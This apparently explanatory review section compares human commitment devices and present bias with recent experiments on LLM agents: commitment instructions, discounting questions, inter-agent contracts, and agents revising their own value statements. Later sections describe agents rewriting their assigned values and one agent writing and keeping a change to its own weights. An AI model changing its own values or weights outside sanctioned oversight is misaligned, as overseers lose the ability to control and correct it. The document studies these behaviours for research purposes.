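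The model showed little of the resolve that Verbeek describes, in which having made a decision is itself a reason not to reconsider it. But the test was harsh because the sentence appeared among the model's own thoughts. A person can refuse friends who invite him to a bar more easily than he can dismiss the thought that he has already decided to join them.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested whether an instruction to commit makes an agent more consistent. Llama-3.1-70B, released in 2024, answered 100 questions ten times each by searching for documents. After the third step, the researchers either told it to commit to a reasoning strategy, gave it a neutral text of the same length, or added nothing. They measured how much the number of steps varied between runs on the same question, as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

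| What the researchers added | Variation in number of steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral text, but the neutral text may itself have made the agent less consistent. Compared with adding nothing, the reduction was 15%, which was no longer statistically significant once Mehta and Datta corrected for multiple comparisons. The instruction didn't improve accuracy. In a separate analysis, the model's internal states were about as similar across runs on questions it consistently got wrong as on those it got right, so agreement between runs doesn't show that an agent has settled on a good answer.

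Neither experiment tested self-binding, because Okcu and colleagues watched a preference form, and Mehta and Datta wrote the instruction themselves. To test resolve, researchers would have to let the agent write down its decision and see whether it kept to that decision when a later step made another option look better.

### Do language models show present bias?

Researchers have mostly looked for present bias by asking models to choose between sums of money at different dates. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries, using the same β and δ as in the gym example. The models clustered at the patient end of both measures. Some answers were hard to interpret as preferences. Four models had a δ above 1, meaning they gave more weight to a reward the longer it was delayed. The median β for Google's Gemini was 1.13, the opposite of present bias.

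*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports what looks like a more human pattern. Its researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and various larger or smaller sums some months later. A hyperbolic curve fitted the answers well, and fitted larger models better than smaller ones. On such a curve, the first months of delay reduce a reward's value proportionally more than later months do. For example, suppose a reward loses value according to

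value = amount ÷ (1 + 0.1 × months of delay)

To the agent, $1,300 in four months is worth $929 today, so it takes $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,300 is worth $500 and the $1,000 about $455, so the agent plans to wait. Once the year has passed, it will reverse its plan and take the $1,000.

The two results are compatible, because a curve can be hyperbolic and still fairly flat. But neither shows that a model made a plan and then abandoned it. A model answering questions about delayed payments receives no money and does no waiting, so its answers may reflect how people write about money and be weak evidence of how it would act on a long task. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) defends using such questions because they isolate preference from effort, attention and planning. But for an agent, something like present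 bias would matter in effort, attention and planning, for instance if it planned to test its code and then skipped the tests at the end.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to this by adapting the marshmallow test, in which a preschool child could eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. At every step, the agent chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later. An agent that gives up early could simply be impatient, so to show present bias, researchers would also have to ask it beforehand how long it planned to wait and find that it regularly gave up sooner.

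### Contracts with other agents

Agents accept restrictions when dealing with one another. *CoopEval* (2026) puts them in games where each does better by being selfish but all do better if they cooperate. The agents propose and then vote on contracts, which share out the gains from cooperating, or mediators, which choose for any player who hands over the decision. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that *CoopEval* found contracts and mediators particularly effective among capable models. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiated the terms themselves and did poorly when the parties were in unequal positions.

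*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested rules that agents made for their own group, which are closer to a constitution. Five agents shared a fishery, and in each round they could write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule could fine an agent for catching too much, move fish between agents or expel someone. When fish were plentiful, groups that could make rules were 22.5 percentage points more likely to survive with all their members. The advantage disappeared when there weren't enough fish to keep everyone alive. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including rules that expelled members, and then voted them down.

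These agreements are all strategic precommitment in Elster's sense, like the general's burned bridge, and they need an enforcer that the agents can't get around. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes commitment devices for agents, points out that a device built into an agent's weights fails if the user shuts the agent down.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have offered a single model a restriction on its own later choices and measured whether it would accept or pay for it. Researchers could adapt the design used at the data entry firm in Mysore by letting an agent choose a penalty for missing a target that it sets itself. They should also offer a contract that penalises doing too much, as Carrera and colleagues did at the gym. Language models often agree with whatever a user suggests, so a model that accepted both contracts would probably just be agreeing.

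### Rewriting their own instructions

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that could revise their own stated values. The researchers placed 25 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert with little water. Each agent had a fixed profile of its values, moral rules, personality and goals, and a copy it could edit after gathering enough important memories. In an experiment that varied how many memories were required, only 8 of 75 agents edited their copy. The number fell from 5 of 25 at the lowest requirement to 1 of 25 at the highest. Many never had the chance, because 36 of the 75 died before the run ended.

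In a longer pilot, the agents added 111 moral rules, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." This resembles a New Year's resolution, and we can't tell whether it was any more effective, because Ng and colleagues measured changes in the text, not in conduct. Another agent revised its profile five times without completing a trade. The prompt showed agents their old and current profiles together and asked whether they had changed, which may have encouraged them to say yes.

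Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, measured what agents accomplished. They gave Claude Opus 5 six programming tasks and a short statement of values to read at the start of every session. Some statements favoured openness, telling the agent to prefer bold changes to safe ones, while others favoured caution and stability. Averaged over the tasks, a run with the open values beat a run with the cautious ones about four times in five. An irrelevant text of similar length made no detectable difference, so the effect came from what the statement said.

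The researchers normally restored the original statement before every session. When they instead let the agent revise its values, the differences in performance narrowed, as the best-performing values did worse and the worst did better. The agents may simply have drifted back towards how the model behaves by default. This fits poorly with goal-content integrity, which would lead us to expect an agent to keep the values it was given. But the agents may have treated the statement as advice on how to code, useful only for reaching their final goal of a good score. If so, they gave up nothing they valued for its own sake by rewriting it.

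An edit to an agent's self-description can keep affecting its behavior after the edit is reversed. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an agent's self-description from careful to quick and decisive, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the old description. Another model scored how decisively the agent answered five difficult questions, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract. The score was 2.0 before the edit, 7.0 after it, and 5.4 once the old description was back, so 68% of the change remained.

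This experiment tests whether an imposed change persists, since Tallam, rather than the agent, made the edit. The cause of the 68% is also unclear. Users rewarded speed and confidence while the agent was building up memories, so an agent that had kept the careful description might have learned the same lesson from them. The experiment had no such group for comparison.

The clearest case of an agent making a lasting change to itself comes from Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*. A model with 27 billion weights did household tasks in a text-based simulation. Between work periods, it studied its record and found that it had wasted about a third of its steps by reasoning until it ran out of room, without choosing an action. It then wrote a small change to its weights and tested the changed version against the old one. It kept a change only if the improvement held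 up on tasks set aside for that check.

In four attempts, the agent kept one change, which it left in place in later attempts. On new tasks, the changed agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the unchanged one. The change altered a bad working habit and left the agent's goal the same. In that respect the agent resembles the drinker on naltrexone, except that the change does not wear off as a dose does. Smaller versions of the model failed to find a change that helped.

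### Which human techniques predicted this?

Human experience with soft commitments predicted the results on promises best. A written goal alone did little for savers on Mindanao, while Save More Tomorrow's automatic deductions worked. Agents' promises likewise did best when a scheduler would act on them without any further decision. The reasons differ, though, because a saver with only a written goal still has to want to save on payday, whereas an agent without a scheduler isn't running when its promise comes due.

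The human evidence on identity was a worse guide to how agents behave. The voter experiments suggested that a few words would have little effect, but a few lines about values changed how well Claude Opus 5 wrote programs. The agent read those lines at the start of every session, while the voters saw their survey once, so repetition may explain some of the difference. When the agent could rewrite the lines, their effect shrank, which is closer to what happens to most people's resolutions.

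Researchers have not yet properly tested commitment contracts against one's own weakness in language-model agents, or shown that working agents have the present bias such contracts are meant to counter. The contracts that have worked for agents are the kind businesses sign with each other, and we can learn little about those from research on savers and smokers.
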